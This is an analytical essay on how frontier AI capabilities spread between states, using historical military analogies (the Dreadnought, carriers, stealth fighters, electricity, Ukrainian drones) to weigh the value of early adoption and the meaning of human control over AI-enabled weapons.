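# The spread of frontier AI among states and the military value of adopting it early

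## What spreads, what counts as an advantage, and what human control means

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A few companies build them, mostly in the United States and China, and armed forces have begun to try them for intelligence analysis, planning and target recognition. A foreign competitor often matches the best model's capabilities within about half a year. Governments therefore have to judge how much a short lead is worth and what they would risk to keep it.

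The three main questions are why frontier AI capabilities spread so quickly, when an armed force gains by using a model before its rivals do, and whether rivals should, even while competing, share practices that keep people in control of the use of force. Much of the disagreement comes from officials and commentators using words such as "lead", "advantage" and "autonomous" loosely.

### Frontier models and their makers

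The underlying technology is the foundation model. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, a paper written at OpenAI, defines this as a large machine-learning model that serves as a base for many tasks. Developers train it on vast datasets and can then adapt it to a particular job. Such a model interests armies because it is easy to adapt from one field to another. Hickey's examples are a medical model that could help with battlefield triage and a customer-service model that could analyse intelligence. The computers that model the climate can also simulate a military campaign, so a rival has trouble telling a civilian programme from a military one.

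The political scientist Michael Horowitz had made a similar point about AI in general. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) argued that AI is an "enabler", closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile or a tank. He was writing about narrow systems, each built for one task, and expected those to matter most to armed forces for the next two decades. That expectation has held up less well than the comparison. By early 2026, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI and International Security*, another OpenAI paper, that specialised functions were giving way to general models.

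At the end of 2026 the frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, a commentary in Fortune. Which of the three leads depends on the test:

- Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stood first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a scorecard that both Anthropic and Google cite, with 65 points, as reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.
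- Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the Arena ranking for 16 to 22 November, which rests on blind votes by users, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site.
- OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design and cybersecurity, in the results that Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, published on 26 November.

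The leading company changes more often than the leading country. American companies held all ten top places in that week's Arena ranking, and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came 22nd. The gap is smaller on some tasks. Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max came ninth in Arena's separate ranking for web-page programming. Estimates of China's overall model lag, the time its models need to match American ones, range from about six months in 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* to possibly nine in Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

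China has far more companies in the race. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University, while Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all maintain their own model families. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a competitive model in June 2026, which by Gul's account it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul infers that China would stay in the race even if one or two of these companies suffered serious setbacks. Presumably this would also be true if a foreign government caused the setbacks.

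### Four things that spread

To say that "AI" has reached another country can mean that any of four things has arrived there, and they behave very differently.

Ideas spread most easily. A researcher can learn from a paper or a blog post that a training technique works, or hear about it at a San Francisco house party, an example given in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Knowing that a method works lets a follower skip the failed experiments. ChinaTalk compares this to drafting in cycling, where the rider behind the leader keeps pace with much less effort. The follower still needs its own data and computing power to turn the idea into a model.

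Model weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, stored as a file. Anyone who has the file and enough computers can run and modify the model without permission. Spies can steal weights, and companies can publish them, as they do with open-weight models. Most of the leading Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, 80,000 Hours notes, though they don't always do so. Alibaba offers Qwen4-Max only as a hosted service, according to the release list in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Once a company has published weights, it cannot recall the copies.

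With hosted access, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests over the internet, often through a programming interface (API). A small state can get frontier capability this way without owning a data centre, but it depends on the provider, which sets the terms of use and can end the service. Customers can also copy part of a model's ability through distillation, which means collecting its outputs in bulk and training another model on them. This costs less than building the ability from scratch.

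The skill to use a model takes the longest of the four to acquire. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on assimilation. He compared having AI without being able to assimilate it to sitting down at a feast with one's jaw wired shut. An armed force has to clear a model for secret data, connect it to its own records, train its staff and find out where the model fails. *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud 2026), a Georgetown student essay, draws a civilian parallel from the work of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. Electricity raised American productivity only decades after the invention of the dynamo, once factories had reorganised around electric power and workers had retrained. Ding also describes how Britain tried and failed to stop its steam engineers from emigrating during the Industrial Revolution, which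 suggests that a state cannot count on keeping such skill to itself.

The distinction matters for policy because a government may be able to switch off hosted access and can slow the theft of weights. It has little control over the spread of ideas, and none over weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Three kinds of lead

President Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times). SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI in general. Trump did not say what a country would have to win, and there are at least three possibilities.

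A country has a lead in building when its companies make the best models. The rankings above measure this lead, and the United States holds it.

A lead in access means being able to use a model that a rival cannot. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, at the same price, but with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic offers it only to organisations that pass its verification and to enterprise customers through its security product. OpenAI likewise limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. An ally that passes this kind of vetting has a lead in access over a rival that does not, even if neither has built a model of its own.

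The third kind of advantage is a lead in use, which means using the model in operations. The British Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw its planes mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies made the carrier a mobile airfield, and Horowitz takes this history as a warning to the United States about AI. Moving from building a technology to using it takes money and organisational flexibility, which he calls adoption capacity.

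A country can get a model first and still field it later than its rival. The leader's head start in operations is L + B − A, where L is the model lag between the two rivals, A is the leader's adoption delay (the time between a model becoming available and the armed force using it in operations), and B is the follower's adoption delay. To take invented figures, suppose the model lag is six months, the leader's armed force takes 24 months to adopt and the follower's takes 12. The head start is then minus six months, meaning the leader fields the model six months after the follower fields an equivalent one. If anything, the formula overstates the leader's head start, because a follower can practise on a weaker model while it waits for an equal one. Still, it suggests that where adoption takes years and the model lag is only months, shortening one's own adoption delay is worth more than another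 month's lead in models.

### What an armed force gains

A state benefits from using a model before others do only if the model improves its forces. A model can do this in several ways, some of which matter more than others.

The most obvious gain is that each analyst can get more done. Project Maven, an American military programme, set out to automate the analysis of drone video. An analyst who once had to watch every hour of footage could then spend that time on the minutes the software flagged.

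Faster decisions are a separate gain. Military planners call the time from detecting a target to firing at it the sensor-to-shooter cycle. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV, describes American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, in which AI is expected to shorten this cycle. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished text.

Better decisions are harder to define, but Pruet and colleagues offer one precise measure, the planning horizon, which is the number of successive decisions over which a planner can reliably foresee the consequences. Some situations contain traps, moves that look attractive but prove harmful several steps later. If a trap closes at the seventh step, a planner who sees five steps ahead walks into it, and one who sees eight can set it on purpose. Seeing a sixth step doesn't help the first planner, but seeing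 a seventh reveals the trap, so a modest improvement in a model could produce a sudden advantage. The argument is theoretical, and nobody has shown that current models can plan reliably that far ahead in a real war, where information is noisy and incomplete.

Finally, a model may let a force do something it could not do before. PYMNTS reports that in testing, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. An attacker could exploit such flaws, and a defender could fix them. Pruet and colleagues offer a thought experiment, not a forecast, in which AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040 navies would face a century's worth of progress, and missile submarines might lose the concealment that makes them a deterrent.

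Of these gains, speed deserves the most suspicion, because a force can become much faster without becoming more likely to win. One reason is that the step being sped up may take only a small share of the total time. If ten hours pass between detection and strike, and analysis takes two of them, software that does the analysis instantly still leaves eight hours of orders, fuelling and flight. Saving two hours would decide whether the strike catches a missile launcher that moves after nine hours, but it would matter little if the target were a bridge.

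The rival also gets faster. Horowitz observes that the machine gun favoured the attacker when only one side had it, but once both sides had it, together with barbed wire, it helped to produce the trench stalemate of the First World War. If two armed forces both halve their decision time, their relative position may not change, but both will have less time to notice a mistake. Pruet and colleagues list escalation spirals among the possible results. Speed also amplifies the effects of good and bad judgement alike, so a planner who looks five steps ahead but misses a trap will reach it sooner.

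### Human control and its three arrangements

The quickest way to save time in a decision is often to remove the person who makes it, which is why the military value of AI and human control belong to one subject. Human control means that people keep enough information, time and authority to decide on the use of force and to stop it. Three arrangements divide the work differently:

1. A person approves each action. The system may find and rank targets, but nothing fires until someone agrees. People often call this having a human "in the loop".
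2. A person supervises. The system selects and attacks by itself while an operator watches and can halt it, as with a defensive gun firing at incoming missiles. This is a human "on the loop".
3. No person takes part once the system has started. A crew launches a drone into an area, loses contact with it, and the drone picks its own target.

The revised American doctrine describes a similar progression, from current systems in which a human initiates actions to future systems in which AI initiates them under human monitoring. It adds that future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

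The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The wording comes from Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The directive did not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published before the 2023 revision. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves commanders considerable discretion.

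A decision-support system, by contrast, gathers information and recommends actions, such as striking a particular target, and a person approves or rejects them. This difference can be small in practice. An officer who receives sixty recommendations an hour has one minute for each and may start approving them out of habit. The officer has the authority to refuse but lacks the time and information to use it. If the software is connected to weapons and a commander removes the approval step, the system becomes an autonomous weapon system, even though the model is unchanged.

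For this reason CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the targeting software as a weapon system, as well as the drone or missile. That would bring more software under weapons policy, but it would also blur the useful distinction between a program that advises and one that fires. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* records that there is no agreed international definition, and *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds that the term is disputed within the American debate too. Even the American definition was due for revision, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

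Loose wording matters most when rivals try to reach an agreement. On 20 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview, Frudd reports, Bessent described it as an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version could require a human to be involved in the decision to attack each target. A commander could satisfy the second by ordering the start of a campaign and then letting the weapons choose their own targets.

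## Battleships, aircraft carriers, stealth aircraft and drones: what adopting first was worth

The advantage an armed force gains by adopting a technology first depends largely on how long its rivals take to follow. Germany needed about three years to match Britain's new battleship of 1906, while the Soviet Union tried for decades to copy American carrier warfare and failed. Scholars disagree about which precedent fits AI and about how to interpret new evidence from the war in Ukraine.

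### Money and organisation

Horowitz's idea of adoption capacity comes from a 2010 book, which Albert Chavez reviewed in Strategic Studies Quarterly under the book's own title, *The Diffusion of Military Power*. Horowitz asks why some new ways of fighting spread widely and others hardly at all, and he answers with two variables:

- Financial intensity is what an innovation costs to adopt. It depends on the price of each unit and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military.
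- Organisational capital is the capacity for change that adopters need. They need a lot of it when an innovation disrupts what a force sees as its main task, or threatens the people who hold status in it, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

Horowitz expects younger forces to change more easily, along with those that spend heavily on research and take a broad view of their task. A state that cannot meet the demands of an innovation can ally with a state that has it, or look for a cheaper way to counter it.

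The table matches his cases to the possible combinations, except for the last row, which is not one of his cases. The judgements in the last column follow from the theory.

| Money needed | Organisational change needed | Case | Who adopts | What being first is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Carrier warfare | Very few navies | A lead that can last decades |
| High | Low | Nuclear weapons | States that can pay | A wide gap over poorer states, which narrows as costs fall |
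| Low | High | Suicide bombing | Newer groups such as al-Qaeda, but not the Provisional IRA | Less than being flexible, because newcomers overtake established groups |
| Low | Low | A consumer drone | Almost anyone | Little, and not for long |

Horowitz tests the theory by comparing its predictions about who would adopt each innovation with who actually did. The evidence is stronger on money than on organisation, because a researcher can look up a navy's budget in advance but can usually judge its flexibility only after it has tried to change. Horowitz himself warned of this circularity when he discussed military culture in 2018. The suicide-bombing case is also less decisive than it looks, because a rival theory based on popular support makes similar predictions for several of the groups.

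### The Dreadnought and the carrier

Britain set out in 1905 to build a battleship that would outclass every other. HMS Dreadnought carried ten heavy guns of a single size, and its steam turbines made it faster than any battleship afloat. *Lessons of the Dreadnought* (2006), an article on Military.com, says Britain built it in secrecy and at unprecedented speed, partly to show the Kaiser that it could outbuild Germany. The ship entered service in December 1906. Germany commissioned its first equivalent, SMS Nassau, in October 1909, and had to widen the Kiel Canal for ships of the new size.

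The ship was expensive, but a navy that already ran battleships needed no new kind of officer to run it. The theory therefore implies that rich naval powers would copy it quickly, and they did. The new design also made older battleships second-rate, and Britain owned more of those than any other country. Horowitz concludes that the change helped Germany gain on Britain after an initial period of inferiority, because Germany had no large old fleet to rebuild or abandon.

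Britain may still have been right to go first. The American and Japanese navies were already planning all-big-gun battleships, so if Britain had waited, one of them might have built the first. When war broke out in 1914, Britain had a larger dreadnought fleet than Germany because its shipyards had kept building more of them, and that capacity mattered more than its three-year head start.

Britain invented the aircraft carrier but lost its advantage. Its navy led the world in battleship warfare and valued aircraft for making it better at that, while American and Japanese officers were less committed to the battleship. In the formula L + B − A, Britain started with a lead in the technology (L), but its own long adoption delay (A) erased that lead.

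In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz adds that the American and Japanese navies needed to project power across the Pacific. This weakens the carrier as a test of his theory. The two navies may have adopted carrier warfare because they needed it more than Britain did, rather than because they were more flexible.

The American advantage in carriers lasted far longer than Britain's with the Dreadnought. By 2018 the Chinese navy had worked on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent. A navy can buy or build the ship, but it needs long practice to learn to launch and recover aircraft at sea while coordinating with the rest of the fleet. Most countries never tried and invested in submarines and anti-ship missiles instead, so the American lead in carrier warfare lasted even as carriers became more vulnerable.

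Sometimes every side has the hardware, and the advantage comes entirely from how one side uses it. All the European powers had railways, rifles and the telegraph by the mid-19th century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move and concentrate an army quickly. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, and Germany defeated France with a better idea of how to use them together. Prussia's advantage shrank once other armies reorganised along the same lines, which suggests that a lead in using technology also fades after rivals have seen it work.

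### Commercial AI and military-only AI

When Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, he asked who pays for the technology. Railways spread quickly because merchants wanted to ship goods, which made it hard for any one country to keep a military advantage from them. Stealth technology, which makes aircraft hard for radar to detect, has no civilian customers. Horowitz called it an outlier that had proved uniquely difficult to copy.

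He expected AI to include both kinds. An algorithm that tags holiday photographs is similar to one that finds vehicles in drone footage, so armed forces around the world could adopt such tools soon after the first one did. A battle-management system, which coordinates a whole operation at machine speed, has no obvious civilian counterpart. Armed forces would have to develop it in secret, and the first to succeed might keep a large lead.

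The cost of computing could affect how long the leaders keep their advantage. Training an advanced algorithm takes a great deal of hardware, but running it afterwards takes much less. If training stays too expensive for most countries, they will have to buy or steal algorithms, and the leaders will keep their advantage for longer. If training gets cheaper, more countries can build their own.

General models have since blurred Horowitz's distinction between commercial and military AI. Project Maven, a military targeting system, relied mainly on computer vision for years but has recently added frontier models, according to Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026). The military now uses a commercial product for a task close to those for which Horowitz saw few civilian equivalents. This makes his fast-spreading scenario more likely for the model itself,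 but the secret data and the connections to weapons are still military-only.

Horowitz was generally sceptical about first-mover advantages, with one exception. In the later essay, he wrote that a general algorithm that could write other algorithms and work across many fields would give its first owner a substantial advantage. In 2018 he had thought it unlikely that one country could consolidate such a lead before others caught up. Predictions that AI will break the historical pattern depend largely on this exception.

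Early adopters can also get hurt. In a 2020 talk summarised by the Pentagon's SMA research programme (SMA, 2020), Horowitz described a cycle in which people first expect too much of a technology, then trust it too little, and finally trust it too much. One of his examples of overconfidence was the Patriot air-defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. An army that waits can learn from others' mistakes.

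### Why a stealth fighter is harder to copy than a battleship

Andrea and Mauro Gilli doubt that copying has become easier. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), they argue that weapons have become exponentially more complex since the late 19th century, so an imitator needs a far more advanced industrial base than it once did, including specialised laboratories, test ranges and experienced workers. They dispute the common belief that rising states can close a military gap cheaply by using the leader's research.

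Much of the knowledge involved is also tacit, meaning people learned it from experience and never wrote it down. *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (The Washington Post, 2019) gives an American example. When the US Navy began refurbishing its Trident warheads in the 1990s, it could not reproduce a material code-named Fogbank that the country had made in the 1980s, because the people who knew how had retired or moved on. Reproducing its own material cost the US $69 million and took more than a decade.

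Andrea and Mauro Gilli's main evidence is that Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to the Dreadnought, while China in 2019 was struggling to match American stealth fighters. Andrea Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, that China should have had the easier task because it had foreign investment, access to foreign technology through trade and an extensive espionage programme. By some estimates, China had stolen more than 50 terabytes of data on American stealth fighters, radars, missiles and engines.

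Engines were the clearest problem. Since the 1980s, China had worked on the type of jet engine that fighters use, and it had spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in the previous decade, yet Mauro Gilli said that its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. The tolerances are extremely small. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) notes that even a 0.1 percent probability of engine failure is unacceptable in a fighter with only one engine. Components that are perfect on their own can also damage each other, as when a part corrodes because of the metal next to it.

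Costs rise steeply near the end of such a project. Engineers on the F-117, an early American stealth aircraft, estimated that the last 10 percent of the work made up 40 percent of the cost. Stolen data therefore helps most when a country has only one or two problems left to solve. This qualification matters for China, which has had seven years since 2019 to work on its engines.

The stealth fighter may be the hardest weapon to copy, so comparing it with a battleship shows how difficult copying can get but is weaker evidence about the average weapon. This calls for some caution about the conclusion that The Diplomat's *Is China’s Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019) draws from this research, that the first mover's advantage may be growing. Gilli and Gilli wrote in a NATO publication that the difficulty applies especially to naval and aerial platforms meant for contested environments.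 The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) also objects that governments would hardly need anti-proliferation treaties if technical barriers were enough to stop weapons spreading. It adds that the brothers say little about the arms trade, through which a state may be able to buy weapons it can't build.

### Which parts of a military AI system resemble which weapon

The parts of a military AI system resemble different weapons. Training a frontier model is most like building a battleship. The principles are widely known, and although the cost is enormous, several rich competitors with the right industries can manage it. The first to succeed should expect others to follow fairly soon.

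A finished AI model is easier to copy than any battleship. Someone who steals the plans for a jet engine still needs metallurgists who can cast the blades, whereas someone who obtains a model's weights can run an identical copy with suitable computers and competent engineers. The kind of tacit knowledge that makes a stealth fighter hard to copy is largely built into the weights, but stealing them doesn't give the thief the ability to train the next version.

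The advanced chips that run the model are closer to jet engines, because a follower can't download the long experience and precise manufacturing needed to make them.

Integrating a model with military equipment is also somewhat like developing a stealth fighter. Engineers have to connect the model to sensors, secret networks and perhaps weapons, and protect the system against enemy hacking and deception. Some of the data they need comes only from experience. Horowitz argues that decades of American wars should have produced useful data for logistics and front-line operations, and that China's large stock of data on its own population would not help much with these.

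But the comparison is limited, because software can often tolerate errors that an engine can't. A program that summarises intelligence reports may be useful even if it is wrong once in fifty times, provided analysts check its work. Its developers can also correct it without rebuilding anything. A program that selects and attacks targets on its own can't tolerate that error rate. A rival should therefore be able to copy an advisory system much sooner than a reliable autonomous weapon, even when both use the same model.

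Adopting frontier AI most resembles adopting the aircraft carrier in the changes it requires to staff and procedures. An army that uses a model only to write its existing reports faster is using it much as the Royal Navy used aircraft between the world wars, mainly to support its battleships.

### What electricity did for armed forces

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe think individual weapons are the wrong comparison for AI. Their paper *Engines of Power* (2021) starts from the economics of general-purpose technologies, which can keep improving, have many uses across many sectors, and depend on other inventions to reach their potential. Electricity is the standard example. The aircraft engine also kept improving, but its uses were too limited to qualify.

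They expect such a technology to change military power in three ways. It enables a wide range of military innovations, many of which nobody foresees at the start. It raises industrial productivity, so a country can produce more and better weapons. Its largest effects come late. The dynamo, for example, reached industry in the 1870s but had its full effect on manufacturing productivity only in the 1920s.

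Military electrification was similarly gradual. The French used searchlights against the Prussian army besieging Paris in 1870–71. Navies later used electricity to fire all of a ship's guns together from a single trigger, and by 1914 about half of the British battle fleet had this system. Radio improved coordination, and then each side began jamming and intercepting the other's signals. Ding and Dafoe date the end of this transformation to the Second World War, about seventy years after the industrial dynamo.

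Ding and Dafoe derive from this what they call the industrial dependency hypothesis, which holds that the armed forces that benefit most are those that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology. Russia was the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904, but its electrical industry was weak and it never took full advantage of its early start. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. To check whether general backwardness was the real explanation, they compare how well Russia kept up with Britain in submarines, a disruptive technology of the same period that was not general-purpose.

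They therefore disagree with Horowitz, who had linked commercial technology to narrower military gaps, though they acknowledge that this was only one of his scenarios. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as adoption. By their standard, an army that has bought a dynamo has not yet adopted electricity. Similarly, a small state that rents access to a foreign AI model would have the technology without the industry behind it. Dozens of states could gain access to similar models within a year and still differ for decades in how they use them.

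Electricity is a single case, however, and factories had to move heavy machinery before they could benefit from it. Adopting AI software may require less rebuilding. Electricity also gave armed forces large gains before the general transformation was complete. An efficient telegraph service helped Prussia mobilise quickly and win in 1870, and one historical assessment ranks radio intelligence as the most important factor in defeating German submarines in the First World War. An armed force could therefore benefit from one good application of AI now, even if Ding and Dafoe are right that the largest effects will take decades.

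### Drones in Ukraine

Andrea and Mauro Gilli were sceptical about drones too. Mauro Gilli told Gady in 2019 that the debate on drone warfare had almost completely faded. He said the drones of the time were vulnerable to basic countermeasures and needed communications and other support that most countries lacked. Russia and Ukraine now each produce millions of unmanned systems a year. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers remotely through an onboard camera.

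He was right that countermeasures would matter. Electronic jamming can block satellite navigation and cut the radio link between drone and pilot, and both sides have had to work around it. One solution, Steckler reports, is for the drone to trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't interrupt. He cites a Kyiv Independent report on Ukraine's effort to catch up with Russia in fibre-optic drones. The advantage passed from drones to jammers and back to drones with cables, and others soon copied the country that found a solution first.

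Another answer is to let software steer the last stretch of the flight, so that the drone no longer needs the link. Drawing on conversations with Ukrainian operators, Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of The Economist, told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk that a pilot in an elite unit might hit the target 70 to 75 percent of the time, and an average one perhaps 15 to 20 percent. With AI guidance over the final few hundred metres, and in some cases up to two kilometres, he said the rate was above 80 percent after about half an hour of training.

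At these rates an average pilot uses five to seven drones for each hit without guidance software, and about 1.25 with it. A guided drone could cost four times as much and still be worth buying. The software also nearly removes the gap between average and elite pilots. In Horowitz's terms, it lowers the organisational demands of drone warfare, which should therefore spread more easily. But Joshi's numbers did not come from a controlled test, and hit rates would fall again if the enemy found a way to deceive the software.

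*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that the war has shortened development cycles from years to months. This measures how quickly engineers produce something new, not how long it gives an advantage. If both sides develop new equipment every few months, each improvement may be obsolete before most units receive it.

Lessons from the war have also reached other countries. According to Kempkey and colleagues, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea exchange battlefield lessons, develop systems together and help each other evade sanctions. Iran contributed the design of the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that flies into its target. Lessons from Russia's use of it in Ukraine went into systems later given to the Houthis in Yemen and to Hezbollah. North Korea agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian factory that builds Shahed-type drones, where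 they would presumably learn how to make them. China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones.

Kempkey and colleagues take these facts from think-tank reports. The evidence for trade is firmer than the evidence for learning, because an estimate of electronics shipments doesn't show what Chinese officers have concluded from the war. Still, the pattern fits the industrial dependency hypothesis rather well. The drones are cheap and their designs have spread widely, but Russia depends on Chinese industry to build them in quantity. The United States has a similar problem. Steckler finds that mass production of autonomous drones would require alternatives to Chinese components, and that these alternatives don't yet exist.

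The drone war is only partial evidence about frontier models. Steckler writes that most drones in Ukraine are only as good as their human pilots, and that those that use AI mostly recognise objects and follow them. Russia's Lancet attack drone does this with a small Nvidia computer on board. A Ukrainian deputy defence minister said in 2024 that Ukraine's Avengers system, which scans drone footage, finds about 12,000 targets a week. These narrow, commercially derived uses have spread quickly, as Horowitz expected.

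A frontier model is much too large for a cheap drone. According to Steckler, even the best object-recognition models that fit on one perform about 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. Models that reason take far longer to decide than combat allows. The large models will mostly serve headquarters from data centres. This changes how they spread, because an enemy headquarters that uses a model leaves no wreckage for soldiers to recover and take apart, as a crashed drone does.

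Headquarters will also find it harder than drone crews do to learn from experience. A drone crew usually knows within minutes whether an attack worked and can change its methods the same day. A staff that uses a model to plan a campaign may wait months for the result, and even then it won't know what would have happened without the model's advice. Armies will probably take longer to learn to use frontier models well than they took with drones, even if the models spread just as fast.

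## Chinese models and the shrinking American lead

The models, at least, have spread quickly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, meaning one that writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a similar model, and published its weights. Open-weight models had taken longer to match the earlier GPT-4, more than a year according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of scores on the WeirdML benchmark.

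Since R1, most independent measurements have put the best Chinese models roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. Whether the gap will last depends on how Chinese companies have kept it so small, and on how many advanced chips they can get.

### From R1 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek probably trained R1 with far less computing than OpenAI had used for o1. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates in its essay *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and speculates that o1 took ten times as many. But R1 was less useful than the excitement about it suggested. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used it for economically valuable work. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security.

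Later Chinese models improved steadily on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI gives 142.2 for DeepSeek's updated R1 of May 2025, 145.6 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November, 148.2 for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and 151.6 for Kimi K2.6 in April. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 that November. Kimi K2.6 thus scored higher than an American model released eight months earlier, but slightly lower than one released five months earlier.

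Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding, the work of building the visible part of websites. It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for general text and cost 40 percent less. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 counted 49 days between the releases of Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, and only seven between those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

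The headline was premature. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did much worse than the best American models on cyber tasks, and by November it had fallen to 22nd place in Arena's general ranking. Still, it was a more useful product than R1. Cloutier and colleagues judge that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

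### How an ability passes from one company to another

Methods are the easiest thing to copy. Companies with a lot of computing power, chiefly Google and OpenAI, developed the most notable ones, including reasoning models, but others can sometimes reproduce them within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, although little information was public.

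If the follower's own training run takes three months, the leader gains another three months before the follower has a model. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on computing for experiments than for final training runs, so knowing about a method evidently saves them only part of the work. American companies can likewise use innovations that DeepSeek has published.

Open weights give the recipient a finished model without the cost of the original training run. DeepSeek, for example, took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and trained them further on answers from its own R1 model. Recipients don't get the original training data or the lessons of failed experiments, but for a state with no AI developer of its own, open weights are the most complete route to advanced AI. After R1's success, several Chinese companies began to publish weights, and Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models.

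In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger "teacher" model, discards the poor answers and trains a "student" model on the good ones. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described how they selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model further. Distillation is attractive because one expensive query can be useful many times, a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters in The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

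Distilling R1 can take little data. Epoch's essay reports that about four billion tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, are enough. But smaller student models are less capable. R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling knowledge. To reason well in many settings, a model usually also has to learn from its own trial and error, which takes additional computing power.

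Researchers who change jobs take tacit knowledge with them, such as which promising ideas failed. They leave behind the computers, the data and, if they obey the law, the code. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for allegedly stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

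There is little good evidence on how much the movement of researchers between companies matters. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and Epoch's essay notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Such movement may well help the United States more than China.

The computing needed to reach a given level of ability also falls over time. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which scores 126 on Epoch's index. Less than three years later, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 146 with a fifth as many training operations. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about one eleventh of the computing, though Epoch labels its estimate of GPT-5's computing speculative.

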